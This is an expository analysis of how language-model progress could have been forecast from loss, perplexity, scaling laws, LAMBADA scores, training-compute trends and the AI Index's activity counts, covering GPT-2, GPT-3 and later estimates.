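Loss is the average of −log P per token, and perplexity is its exponential. With natural logarithms the unit of loss is the nat. With base-2 logarithms it is the bit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits per character (BPC) is the total number of bits for the whole text divided by the number of characters, c:

BPC = −(1/c) Σ log₂ P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a sentence starts with "She" and continues "boiled the kettle". A model gives "boiled" a probability of 1/32, then "the" 1/2, then "kettle" 1/8. The three words take 5, 1 and 3 bits to encode, a total of 9 bits. The average is 3 bits per word (2.08 nats), so the perplexity is 2³ = 8. Counting the space before each word, there are 18 characters, which gives 0.5 bits per character.

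A model that predicts text better can also compress it into a smaller file, because a word to which the model assigns probability P can be encoded in about −log₂ P bits and decoded by anyone with the same model. The Hutter Prize, launched in 2006, is a contest to compress the first 100 megabytes of a copy of English Wikipedia. At 1.6 bits per character, the text shrinks to about 20 megabytes, and at 1.27 to about 16, not counting the size of the program that unpacks it.

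All three measures are hard to interpret. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* explains that a perplexity means little unless one also knows how the researchers prepared the text, what units the model predicts and how much earlier text it can see. A model that predicts letters can have a far lower perplexity than one that predicts words, even if it is no better. Loss also has no known perfect score like accuracy's 100%, because writers are partly unpredictable and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on English.

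### Why prediction might reflect understanding

The EFF tracker, Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, reproduces a passage from LAMBADA, a test in which people can guess the last word of a sentence only if they have read the lines before it. In the passage, a woman tells a nervous man that she has already focused on her friend and that he only has to click the shutter. He nods, throws away his cigarette and takes the ____. The missing word is "camera", which does not appear in the passage. It is hard to see how anyone could guess it without working out what the two people are doing.

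Radford, Wu and colleagues make a more general argument in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper. They point out that people often do tasks in writing on the web. For example, someone might quote a French sentence and then give the English in brackets. A model that predicts the bracketed words well has in effect translated the sentence. Doing a task means estimating P(output | input, task). If a page contains the task, the input and the output in that order, the output is the next stretch of text, so a perfect predictor of text would also do the task perfectly.

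No real model predicts text perfectly, and Radford and colleagues acknowledged that how close training could get in practice was an open question. In their preliminary experiments on a toy version of the problem, large enough models learned several tasks by predicting text, but much more slowly than with explicit teaching.

A bigger problem for a dashboard is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have nothing to do with any task that people would pay for. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 10% to 100%, the average loss falls by ln(10)/10,000, or about 0.0002 nats, which nobody would notice on a chart. A falling loss was therefore a reason to expect useful abilities at some point, but people couldn't tell from it which ones would appear or when.

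### The Hutter Prize text and Shannon's range

The EFF tracker listed neural networks' scores on the Hutter Prize text from 2011 to March 2017. The table shows the main records, plus two later ones missing from the tracker.

| Date | Bits per character | System |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 1.60 | Recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time |
| February 2015 | 1.58 | Recurrent network |
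| July 2015 | 1.47 | Recurrent network |
| July 2016 | 1.32 | Recurrent network |
| March 2017 | 1.27 | Recurrent network |
| January 2019 | 0.99 | Transformer-XL |
| February 2019 | 0.93 | GPT-2, with no training on Wikipedia |

Above the scores, Eckersley and Nasser gave a human range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, from a 1951 paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The March 2017 record was just inside that range. They also warned that later estimates varied with the text and were much higher for some, but a hasty reader could have concluded that machines now predicted English as well as people did.

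The comparison was very loose. Shannon had people guess letters in 100 short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, using an alphabet of 26 letters, or 27 symbols with the space. The Wikipedia file also has capitals, digits, punctuation and formatting code, some of it repetitive, so it is unclear which text is easier to predict. The Gradient reports a result that gave reason to distrust the human range. In 1996, Teahan and Cleary reached 1.46 bits per character on the last chapter of the same biography, less than 0.2 bits outside that range. Their program predicted each symbol from at most the five before it, without any understanding of the subject.

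*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models more directly. Sixty people guessed the next token in passages from the web. They were right in 29% of 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and the seven people who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest. Unfamiliar tokens may explain part of the gap, since it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. In a second experiment, 54 people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and the researchers used these judgments to make a rough estimate of human perplexity. People again did worse than models about the size of GPT-2.

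Reaching human level is therefore a poor warning sign on this indicator, because models passed it while they were still of little practical use. The comparison could also mislead if the estimate of human level was wrong. Shlegeris and colleagues trace a 2020 claim that people have a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure came from a curve that other researchers had fitted to ratings of sentences written by much weaker models and then extended far beyond the data. Anyone who believed it would have thought GPT-3 was well behind people at a task where it was probably well ahead.

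### No break when the Transformer arrived

The EFF also charted perplexity on the Penn Treebank, the *Wall Street Journal* text that the parsing tests use. The record improved fairly smoothly from at least 2014, and continued at about the same rate in late 2017 and 2018, when the first Transformer language models appeared. Progress on the Hutter Prize text was similarly steady. The best score fell by 0.31 bits per character in the 25 months to March 2017, and by 0.28 in the next 22 months, which included the switch to Transformers. Both declines average between 0.012 and 0.013 bits per character a month.

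A reader would have seen no bend in the curve, but this doesn't mean that the Transformer made little difference. Its great advantage was speed on large amounts of text, which helped little on the Penn Treebank, which has only about a million words of training text. On WikiText-103, a collection of 103 million words from Wikipedia, The Gradient notes that the record perplexity fell from 40.8 to 16.4 in less than two years.

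A chart of records also hides changes of method. The line of best scores can look smooth even if no single method improved smoothly, because one approach can take over as another slows down. The smooth trend made further progress likely. But it was almost no evidence for or against the arrival of prompting (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because the line would have looked the same if language models had remained what they mostly were in 2017, components of translation and speech-recognition systems.

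### GPT-2's results without task training

The teams that held these records had normally trained their models on the same kind of text as the test. GPT-2 had no such training but still set records on seven of the eight text-prediction data sets that Radford and colleagues tried. The table shows some of its scores, with GPT-3's where Brown and colleagues reported them. Brown and colleagues left out the Wikipedia tests because GPT-3 had trained on the articles.

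| Test | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | GPT-3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 | 20.50 |
| WikiText-2, perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 | – |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.2% | 63.2% | 76.2% |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 | – |

GPT-2 did badly on One Billion Word, probably in part because that collection has its sentences in random order, which leaves no long passages to learn from. But it cut the record perplexity on the Penn Treebank by 23% in one step. This was better evidence of the coming change than the years of smooth progress before it, because a general model had beaten models trained on the same kind of text as the test. A dashboard could have shown this by marking which systems had such training.

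GPT-2 was much weaker on practical tasks. It scored 11.5 BLEU in translation from French to English, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. The score still surprised the researchers, because they had removed non-English pages from the training text and only 10 megabytes of French had slipped through. To get summaries, they typed "TL;DR:" after a news article. GPT-2's average score was 21.4 with this hint and 15.0 without it, while three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The summaries were poor, but the result was notable because a few typed characters had changed what the model was doing.

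Radford and colleagues described GPT-2's zero-shot performance as "still far from use-able". In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected these abilities to improve with more computation and data, and urged governments to measure the progress of such systems more systematically.

### Scaling laws

OpenAI was not the first to expect such improvement. In December 2017, a month after the first AI Index, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, published experiments that had taken about 50 years of processor time. They worked at the Chinese company Baidu. They trained models on ever larger portions of a data set, choosing the best model size each time, and found that error followed a power law:

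ε(m) = α · m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. For models that predict words, β was about −0.066, so ten times more data multiplied the error by 10^−0.066, or 0.86, a 14% reduction. For models that predict characters, β was about −0.094. Existing theory mostly suggested −0.5 or −1. With −0.5, the same tenfold increase would have cut the error by 68%.

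Different network designs gave curves of almost the same slope, and a better design only moved the whole curve down. This helps explain why new designs are so hard to see on the charts. It also meant a company could estimate in advance how much data and computation a given improvement would require. But a reader in 2017 could just as easily have found the paper discouraging, because Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need much more data to become much more accurate.

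In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that nobody had yet quantified how much error would change with the size of the model in a form that allowed predictions. Four months later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did this for Transformers. Most of them worked at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary) and fitted

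L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. They found similar laws for data and computation, each of which holds as long as the other factors are not in short supply.

| Ten times more | Exponent | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training text | 0.095 | 20% |
| Training compute, spent in the best way | 0.050 | 11% |

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30 nats per token. With 15 billion it gives 1.93, so perplexity falls from about 10 to about 7.

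Whether that is a lot depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the laws as a case of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of the model or the data lowers the loss by only a few percent. However, textbooks now usually write such laws with a floor, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) does:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^−α

L∞ is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. Kaplan and colleagues did not include this term, but they knew the curve must flatten somewhere and made a very rough guess of 1.7 nats per token. If that guess is right, the step from 2.30 to 1.93 removes about 60% of the removable loss. The gain could be described as small or very large, and in January 2020 nobody could say which description was better.

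The law's first serious test came in the same year, when Brown and colleagues trained the GPT-3 models. They extended the trend in training compute by a factor of about 100 and saw at most a slight departure from the line. The law predicted loss very well, but only four months ahead, and no AI Index came out in between. Jack Clark, a member of the Index's steering committee, had probably known about the result for longer, since Kaplan and colleagues thank him, among others, for discussions and feedback on drafts.

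The same paper warns that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". It compares loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth overall and give no indication of the technologies behind it.

### LAMBADA from GPT-2 to GPT-3

The link between loss and ability is easiest to look for on LAMBADA, because the task is to predict a word. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and published LAMBADA scores for all of them.

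| Model | Parameters | Penn Treebank perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 65.85 | 46.0% |
| GPT-2, second | 345 million | 47.33 | 55.5% |
| GPT-2, third | 762 million | 40.31 | 60.1% |
| GPT-2, full size | 1.5 billion | 35.76 | 63.2% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.50 | 76.2% |

Among the GPT-2 models, each 0.1-nat reduction in Penn Treebank loss came with a gain of about 2.8 percentage points in LAMBADA accuracy. GPT-3's loss was 0.56 nats lower than the largest GPT-2 model's, so a straight line through the GPT-2 results predicts an accuracy of 79% for GPT-3. It scored 76.2%, which is close to the prediction for a model more than 100 times as large.

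A forecaster in 2019 would have had to estimate GPT-3's perplexity. A power law through the smallest and largest GPT-2 models gives a perplexity of about 15 for 175 billion parameters, which implies 89% accuracy on LAMBADA. The relationship between perplexity and accuracy held, but the predicted perplexity was too low, which made the predicted accuracy too high.

Researchers also drew the opposite conclusion from LAMBADA. Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters, raised the record to 68.0% in early 2020, only 1.5 points better than a model half its size. Brown and colleagues quote critics who took this as a sign that growing hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Yet GPT-3's gain over Turing-NLG works out at 2.4 points per doubling of parameters, which is also small. A scaling law predicts small gains per doubling, and the critics mistook them for a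 sign that the gains were about to stop.

With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3's accuracy rose by another 10 points to 86.4%. The examples showed that the answer had to be a single word that ends the sentence, which nothing else in the input specifies. In the same format, the smallest GPT-3 model lost almost 20 points. A trend line through zero-shot scores shows neither effect. The ability to learn from examples in the prompt was central to the change in 2020, and here it raised GPT-3's accuracy beyond what one would have expected from the loss.

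These numbers are less reliable than they look. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) notes that about 57% of the LAMBADA test examples appeared in GPT-3's training data, though Brown and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference to the score. Scores also depend on the version of the test. The 2021 paper's model, T0, scored 27.8% on the official text and 40.5% on the variant OpenAI used.

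Still, other researchers found the same relation. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher, reports results for six models with 44 million to 280 billion parameters. As perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 41.5 to 8.1, LAMBADA accuracy rose from 30.1% to 74.5%. Each 0.1-nat drop in loss came with a gain of about 3 percentage points for the small models and about 2 for the largest.

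### From lower loss to useful abilities

Most useful tasks are less like word prediction than LAMBADA is, and it was not known how a model's loss related to its performance on them. In the autumn of 2019, The Gradient observed that papers rarely reported this relationship and that there had been no research on the correlation. Kaplan and colleagues listed the same question as important future work. So even a reader who accepted the scaling laws in January 2020 could have forecast a model's loss but not how well it would perform most useful tasks.

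In 2020, after GPT-3 had appeared, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used results from the eight model sizes in the GPT-3 paper to project how larger models would do on the same benchmarks. Finnveden rescaled each score so that chance was 0 and the maximum was 1, then plotted it against loss. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly and in a similar way. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a test built by looking for questions that models get wrong. On these, the smaller models showed almost no progress and then GPT-3 did noticeably better, so an extrapolation from the seven smaller models would have missed the improvement on all three.

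How well such extrapolations hold up depends on what is on the horizontal axis. In 2022, DeepMind researchers fitted a new scaling law with different coefficients, which favoured smaller models and more text. In a comment on *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, the follow-up in which Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs, one reader estimated by eye that results which needed 10²⁷ operations under the old laws would now need only 10²⁵. If that is roughly right, a forecast based on computation or money could be off by a factor of 100, while one based on loss could still hold. Extrapolation is also difficult because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, and the speed at which they rise from the bottom is a poor guide to how they will approach the top.

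A high score would not have shown whether a model was useful either. Researchers can use a prompt to test whether a model can write a convincing news article. But a journalist also decides what is news, whom to call and whether to believe them, and none of GPT-3's benchmarks tested those decisions.

The sharpest dispute is about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extending the small models' scores. In reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule.

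Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each digit right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. If errors are independent, the score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A chart of the score would therefore show a sudden take-off even though p rose steadily.

The scoring rule seems to account for only part of GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from below 10% for the next size down to 80% for the full model. If the answers have three digits, those scores correspond to a per-digit accuracy, p, of below 0.46 for the smaller model and about 0.93 for the full one. That is a smaller jump, but still at least a doubling. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that scoring rules exaggerate jumps, and a dashboard that gave partial credit would have given warning of some of them. But its makers would have had to choose the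 right tasks beforehand, and people who want a sum done care about whether the whole answer is right.

Later work mostly supports the view that the jumps are somewhat predictable. When researchers place models from many families on a common scale of capability, several apparently sudden abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, and they can estimate where it rises using only small models. They can also use a model's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it will work as an agent, even for a model like GPT-4.

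Such predictions work best when little changes apart from scale. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies how design decisions affect performance on tasks, points out that researchers usually fit scaling laws with the architecture and training data held constant, and that the fitted form may change with either. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats a scaling law as a local description of the experiments behind it that may not hold elsewhere. This is a smaller problem for a laboratory planning a larger version of its own model than for anyone who wants early warning of a change like the one after 2017, which began with a new architecture and continued with a new kind of training text.

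## Training compute and training cost

Under the scaling laws, a model's loss depends on its training compute, so a reader who trusted those laws in 2020 still had to estimate how much compute developers would buy. The AI Index had figures on this that seemed to conflict. The compute used in the largest training runs was rising enormously, while the cost of training a system to a fixed standard was falling sharply.

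### Estimating training compute

Developers often leave the number of operations out of their papers, so other researchers have to estimate it. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best-known early estimates come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a post from May of that year. Where a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations:

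training compute = 2 × 3 × M × N × E

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the network needs to process one example, N is the number of examples, and E is the number of times training goes through all of them. The factor of 2 is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The factor of 3 covers making the prediction and then adjusting the parameters, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction.

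Where a paper gave too little detail, they estimated training compute by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed reached in practice, which they usually assumed to be 33%.

OpenAI could estimate training compute in two ways for AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular for recognising images. Counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, based on 1.2 million photographs shown 90 times each, at 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per showing. Using the reported hardware and training time, two graphics cards for five or six days, gave 0.0058. The two methods do not always agree so closely, and OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

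These figures cover only the final training run. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues point out in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) that teams often train a system several times to find good settings and don't report the extra runs. The full cost of developing a system is therefore higher than the cost of its final run.

### The 3.4-month trend

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, roughly the historical pace of improvement in computer chips, would have given a sevenfold increase. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

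The chart showed 15 systems. Most recognised images, four played games, two translated between languages and one transcribed speech. None was a pretrained language model. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained to play Go entirely through games against itself, was at the top.

OpenAI left the Transformer off the chart and listed it in an appendix of noteworthy results that had needed only modest compute. It estimated that training the Transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero had used about 20,000 times as much. Anyone who judged importance by training compute in 2018 would have paid attention to AlphaGo Zero and ignored the Transformer, the design later used in GPT-3.

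The 2019 AI Index reproduced the analysis and reported that compute in the largest runs "has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012". But the newest system in the data, AlphaZero, dated from December 2017. The Index therefore presented the trend as current without data from the previous two years. If the trend had continued, the largest run would have grown another 130-fold in that time.

### From AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3

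GPT-3 offers a simple test of the trend as a forecast. In July 2018, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, gave AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. This fits OpenAI's own figures, since 300,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058 is 1,740. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, and GPT-3 appeared 31 months later, in May 2020. At 3.4 months per doubling, that is 9.1 doublings:

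1,860 × 2^(31/3.4) ≈ 1,860 × 555 ≈ 1,030,000 petaflop/s-days

GPT-3's developers reported that training it took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying 175 billion parameters by 300 billion training tokens and six operations per parameter per token gives the same amount, about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The projection was about 280 times too high, so an error of a factor of two or three in either estimate wouldn't change the conclusion.

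The largest run had roughly doubled in 31 months, slower than the two-year doubling OpenAI had used for comparison. Alex Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) counts around ten doublings between 2015 and 2018 and less than one between 2018 and 2021. The trend had ended around when OpenAI published it. Lyzhov estimated that the trend implied a run with only about 100 times GPT-3's compute by early 2021, probably because he measured from the fitted line, and AlphaGo Zero was well above it.

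Some readers missed this slowdown. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* treats GPT-3 as proof that the trend "held steady" because it reached the predicted range of thousands of petaflop/s-days, but AlphaGo Zero had nearly reached that range in 2017.

Carey had argued that cost would end the trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preparatory runs, and assumed that no private company would spend more than $20 billion on one experiment. On those figures, companies could sustain the trend for another 3.5 to 4.5 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected five more years of growth on existing hardware technology. Both forecasts were too long, although Carey described his figures as upper limits. Estimates of GPT-3's training cost run from $4.6 million to $12 million, so a run 280 times as large would have cost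 between $1.3 billion and $3.4 billion at the same prices. The richest companies had that much money, but in 2020 nobody had a good enough reason to spend it on a single model.

*Training compute of frontier AI models*, a May 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, suggests another reason for the slowdown. Epoch AI is a research group that maintains a database of AI systems and their training compute. Early deep-learning experiments used a tiny share of the computing power that available hardware could provide, so researchers could expand them quickly by adding graphics cards. Beyond about 10²² operations, or 116 petaflop/s-days, they needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but if the explanation is right, the 3.4-month trend was partly a one-off catch-up with the available hardware.

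AlphaGo Zero was also an unusual system to extrapolate from. Most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data, a step that isn't needed when a model trains on text people have already written. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

The failed projection matters less for language models than it appears to, because GPT-3 did not require the projected growth in compute. Training GPT-3 took about twice the compute DeepMind had used on a board game in 2017, so compute on the necessary scale was affordable two and a half years before anyone used it for a language model.

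### The price of a fixed result

The AI Index's cost figures came from DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train a system to a set standard as quickly or cheaply as possible. For images, the standard was 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. The 2019 AI Index reported that the price of renting enough computing power to reach this standard fell from $2,323 in October 2017 to just over $12 in September 2018. The 2021 AI Index gave a price of $7.43 in 2020, but put the October 2017 price at about $1,100.

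Both starting prices appear in the contest's results table, Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training*. The organisers submitted two entries that month, one at $2,323.39 and the other at $1,112.64, using different chips and software. By 2020 the price had fallen about 150-fold from the lower figure and more than 300-fold from the higher one.

From either starting point, nearly all of the fall in price came in the first year. The price then dropped by only about 40% between September 2018 and the end of the contest in March 2020. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* credits the early gains to changes in hardware, software and training methods. Engineers could probably have made many of these changes earlier, but had no contest to reward them.

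The training times are harder to interpret. The 2019 edition gives about three hours for October 2017 on one page and 13 days on the next. Its latest figure, 88 seconds in July 2019, comes from MLPerf, a successor contest with a different accuracy measure. The 2021 edition used MLPerf throughout:

| Date | Fastest ImageNet training | Chips | Chips × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 6.2 minutes | 640 | about 4,000 |
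| June 2019 | 1.3 minutes | 1,024 | about 1,300 |
| July 2020 | 47 seconds | 4,096 | about 3,200 |

Training became eight times faster between 2018 and 2020, but the winning team used more than six times as many chips. Total chip time fell by only about a fifth, and this comparison is rough because the chips changed. The table mostly shows that engineers had become good at dividing one training run among thousands of chips, a skill needed for any very large system, including very large language models.

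Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, argued for measuring progress in training methods as DAWNBench did, by tracking the resources needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Such a measure necessarily falls as methods and chips improve, but the cost of the best system depends on how much its developers decide to spend.

Suppose a result takes 100 units of compute at $1 each. A year later, better methods need only 50 units, and a dollar buys 1.5 units, so the same result costs about $33. A company that wants the best system will aim for a better result. If it triples its budget from $100 to $300, it can buy 450 units, which now achieve as much as 900 would have a year earlier. The improvements that make an old result cheaper also give companies more for their money when they build the best systems, which can be a reason to spend more.

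The same happened with language models. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that he could train a slightly better model for about $73 in January 2026. Over roughly the same period, the best models became far more expensive to train.

The ImageNet price was therefore a misleading indicator for someone watching for general-purpose language models. It suggested that almost anyone would soon be able to afford to train cutting-edge AI, but the most important system of 2020 cost millions of dollars to train. The 2019 edition also reported that the price of training a system to a modest standard on SQuAD, the reading test, had fallen from $8 to 57 cents. Although SQuAD was a language task, the price gave no indication of what a company might get by spending a million times as much.

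### Later estimates of the growth rate

Researchers have since replaced the 3.4-month figure with slower ones based on more systems.

| Analysis | Systems | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 systems with high compute, 2012–2017 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Exceptionally large systems, 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 9.9 months |
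| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time, after 2018, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 AI systems and thought that OpenAI had fitted one line to two trends. In their account, a few companies began training exceptionally large systems in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, while the compute used to train ordinary systems kept growing at its usual rate. They picked out the exceptionally large systems by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

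Even a slower growth rate would have projected far too much compute for GPT-3. At 4.2-fold a year, AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days become about 76,000 by May 2020, 21 times what GPT-3 used. The method works much better from a more typical starting point. Epoch AI extended GPT-3's compute at fourfold a year and got 10²⁵ operations for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Its estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch AI ran this test in hindsight, and with only the data available before GPT-3, it would have used rates between three- and sevenfold a year.

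Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, and the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, close to the reported fivefold, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth.

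The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. If both rates continue, those runs must last longer or use a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the main trends to last until 2030.

### Room for growth in language models

Readers of OpenAI's chart would have learned the most by comparing AlphaGo Zero with systems that had used very little compute. In June 2018, a month after publishing the chart, OpenAI announced the first GPT, which it had trained on eight graphics chips for a month. It put the training compute at 0.96 petaflop/s-days, about 1/1,900 of AlphaGo Zero's. OpenAI said that the model had needed only one ordinary machine and a few thousand books, that there was "significant room for improvement" with more compute and data, and that the model could begin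 to do some tasks without training on them.

A reader of these two posts could have worked out that a company willing to use as much compute on text as DeepMind had on Go could train a model with nearly 2,000 times GPT's compute. GPT-3 appeared 23 months later and used about 3,800 times GPT's compute. The comparison with Go came much closer to that figure than the 3.4-month trend did.

But it did not distinguish language models from other systems. OpenAI's figures were about 0.3 petaflop/s-days for a leading speech recogniser and 0.12 for a leading image classifier, so both had even more room for growth than GPT. Compute data could show that a company could afford to make any of these systems thousands of times larger, but a reader needed evidence of how each one improved with size to guess which would benefit most.

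People could also disagree about what growth in compute meant for AI as a whole. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Ben Garfinkel argued that OpenAI's data could just as easily be a reason not to expect extremely capable systems sooner. If going from labelling photographs to mastering Go had taken 300,000 times more compute, perhaps progress was very expensive and would slow when the money ran out.

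A separate chart for language models would have told readers more than the total did. In 2019, OpenAI added a graph that split its data by field, but this was another view of the same data, in which the latest language systems were for translation. Estimates for the main pretrained models show what a more current version would have looked like:

| Model | Date | Training compute, petaflop/s-days |
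|---|---|---|
| Transformer, for translation | June 2017 | 0.089 |
| GPT | June 2018 | 0.96 |
| BERT-Large | October 2018 | 6.2 |
| T5, largest version | October 2019 | 382 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3,640 |

Training compute for language models grew about 400-fold in the 16 months between GPT and T5, a doubling time of less than two months. The compute used in the largest training run of any kind had barely changed since 2017, and language models were rapidly catching up. Epoch AI later estimated that they reached the same level around mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3.

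If the December 2019 AI Index had included this chart and extended the line from GPT to T5, it would have projected about 5,200 petaflop/s-days for May 2020, only 1.4 times the true figure. The accuracy is partly luck, since the line rests on a few models that are easy to pick out in hindsight. Readers would still have learned, five months ahead, that companies were putting far more compute into language models, but they would not have learned about prompting, because T5, the largest model on the chart at that point, still relied on fine-tuning.

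## Counts of papers, investment and public interest

Most of the early AI Index tracked activity around AI rather than test scores or computing power. The 2018 edition spent 37 pages on how many people were studying AI, publishing on it, investing in it or talking about it, and seven on technical performance. Such figures suited a policy debate about public funding. Raymond Perrault, one of the index's founders, said in Stanford HAI's *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI* that people who want more government money may choose numbers that show underinvestment, while others choose numbers that show heavy spending. Counts that both sides accept are useful in that debate, but they are a poor substitute for measuring the technology. Aiken complained in *Catherine Aiken's Testimony Before the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* that test scores, patents and investment "have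 come to define AI progress" when they are only steps along the way.

### What the 2018 edition counted

Shoham and colleagues disclosed most of the weaknesses in the last column themselves, usually in an appendix.

| Indicator | What the edition reported | Latest data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | AI papers up eightfold since 1996, computer science sixfold | 2017 | Counts papers of any quality |
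| Course enrolment | Introductory machine-learning classes at leading US universities five times as large as in 2012 | 2017 | Depends on how many places universities offer |
| Conference attendance | NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, at 4.8 times its 2012 size | 2018 | Organisers book venues over a year ahead |
| Start-up funding | US venture capital for AI up 4.5-fold since 2013 | 2017 | Includes firms that only use AI |
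| Job adverts | Openings that require deep learning up 35-fold in two years | 2017 | One advert can count under several skills |
| Patents | About 30% from the US, 16% each from South Korea and Japan | 2014 | Long delay before publication |
| Robot installations | China up 500% since 2012 | 2017 | Most industrial robots use little AI |
| GitHub stars (users' bookmarks for software) | Google's TensorFlow far ahead of its rivals | 2018 | The same software serves many kinds of model |
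| Media tone | Positive share of articles up from 12% to 30% in early 2016 | 2018 | Covers AI of every kind |

The patent charts had the longest delay, at four years. They stopped in 2014, two and a half years before the Transformer, because so many later applications were still unpublished. With the same delay, patents from 2018, the year of GPT and BERT, would first have appeared in a December 2022 edition, just after the release of ChatGPT.

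In the same edition, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, objected to the robot figures. He wrote that many sources count industrial robots with very little or no AI, which makes shipments a poor measure of progress. He suggested counting machines that do use AI, such as drones and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. According to the appendix, nobody knew what share of installed robots ran AI software. Brooks's count would have been a better measure of robotics, but it would have given readers no information about progress in language.

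Venture funding for AI companies grew 4.5-fold, but all US venture funding doubled over the same period, so in proportional terms about half of the growth came from a general boom in start-ups. The compilers checked a sample of 109 of the AI companies and judged that only 62% developed AI systems themselves. The figures also left out what established companies spent on their own research, including Google's work on the Transformer and BERT, two of the main steps towards today's language models.

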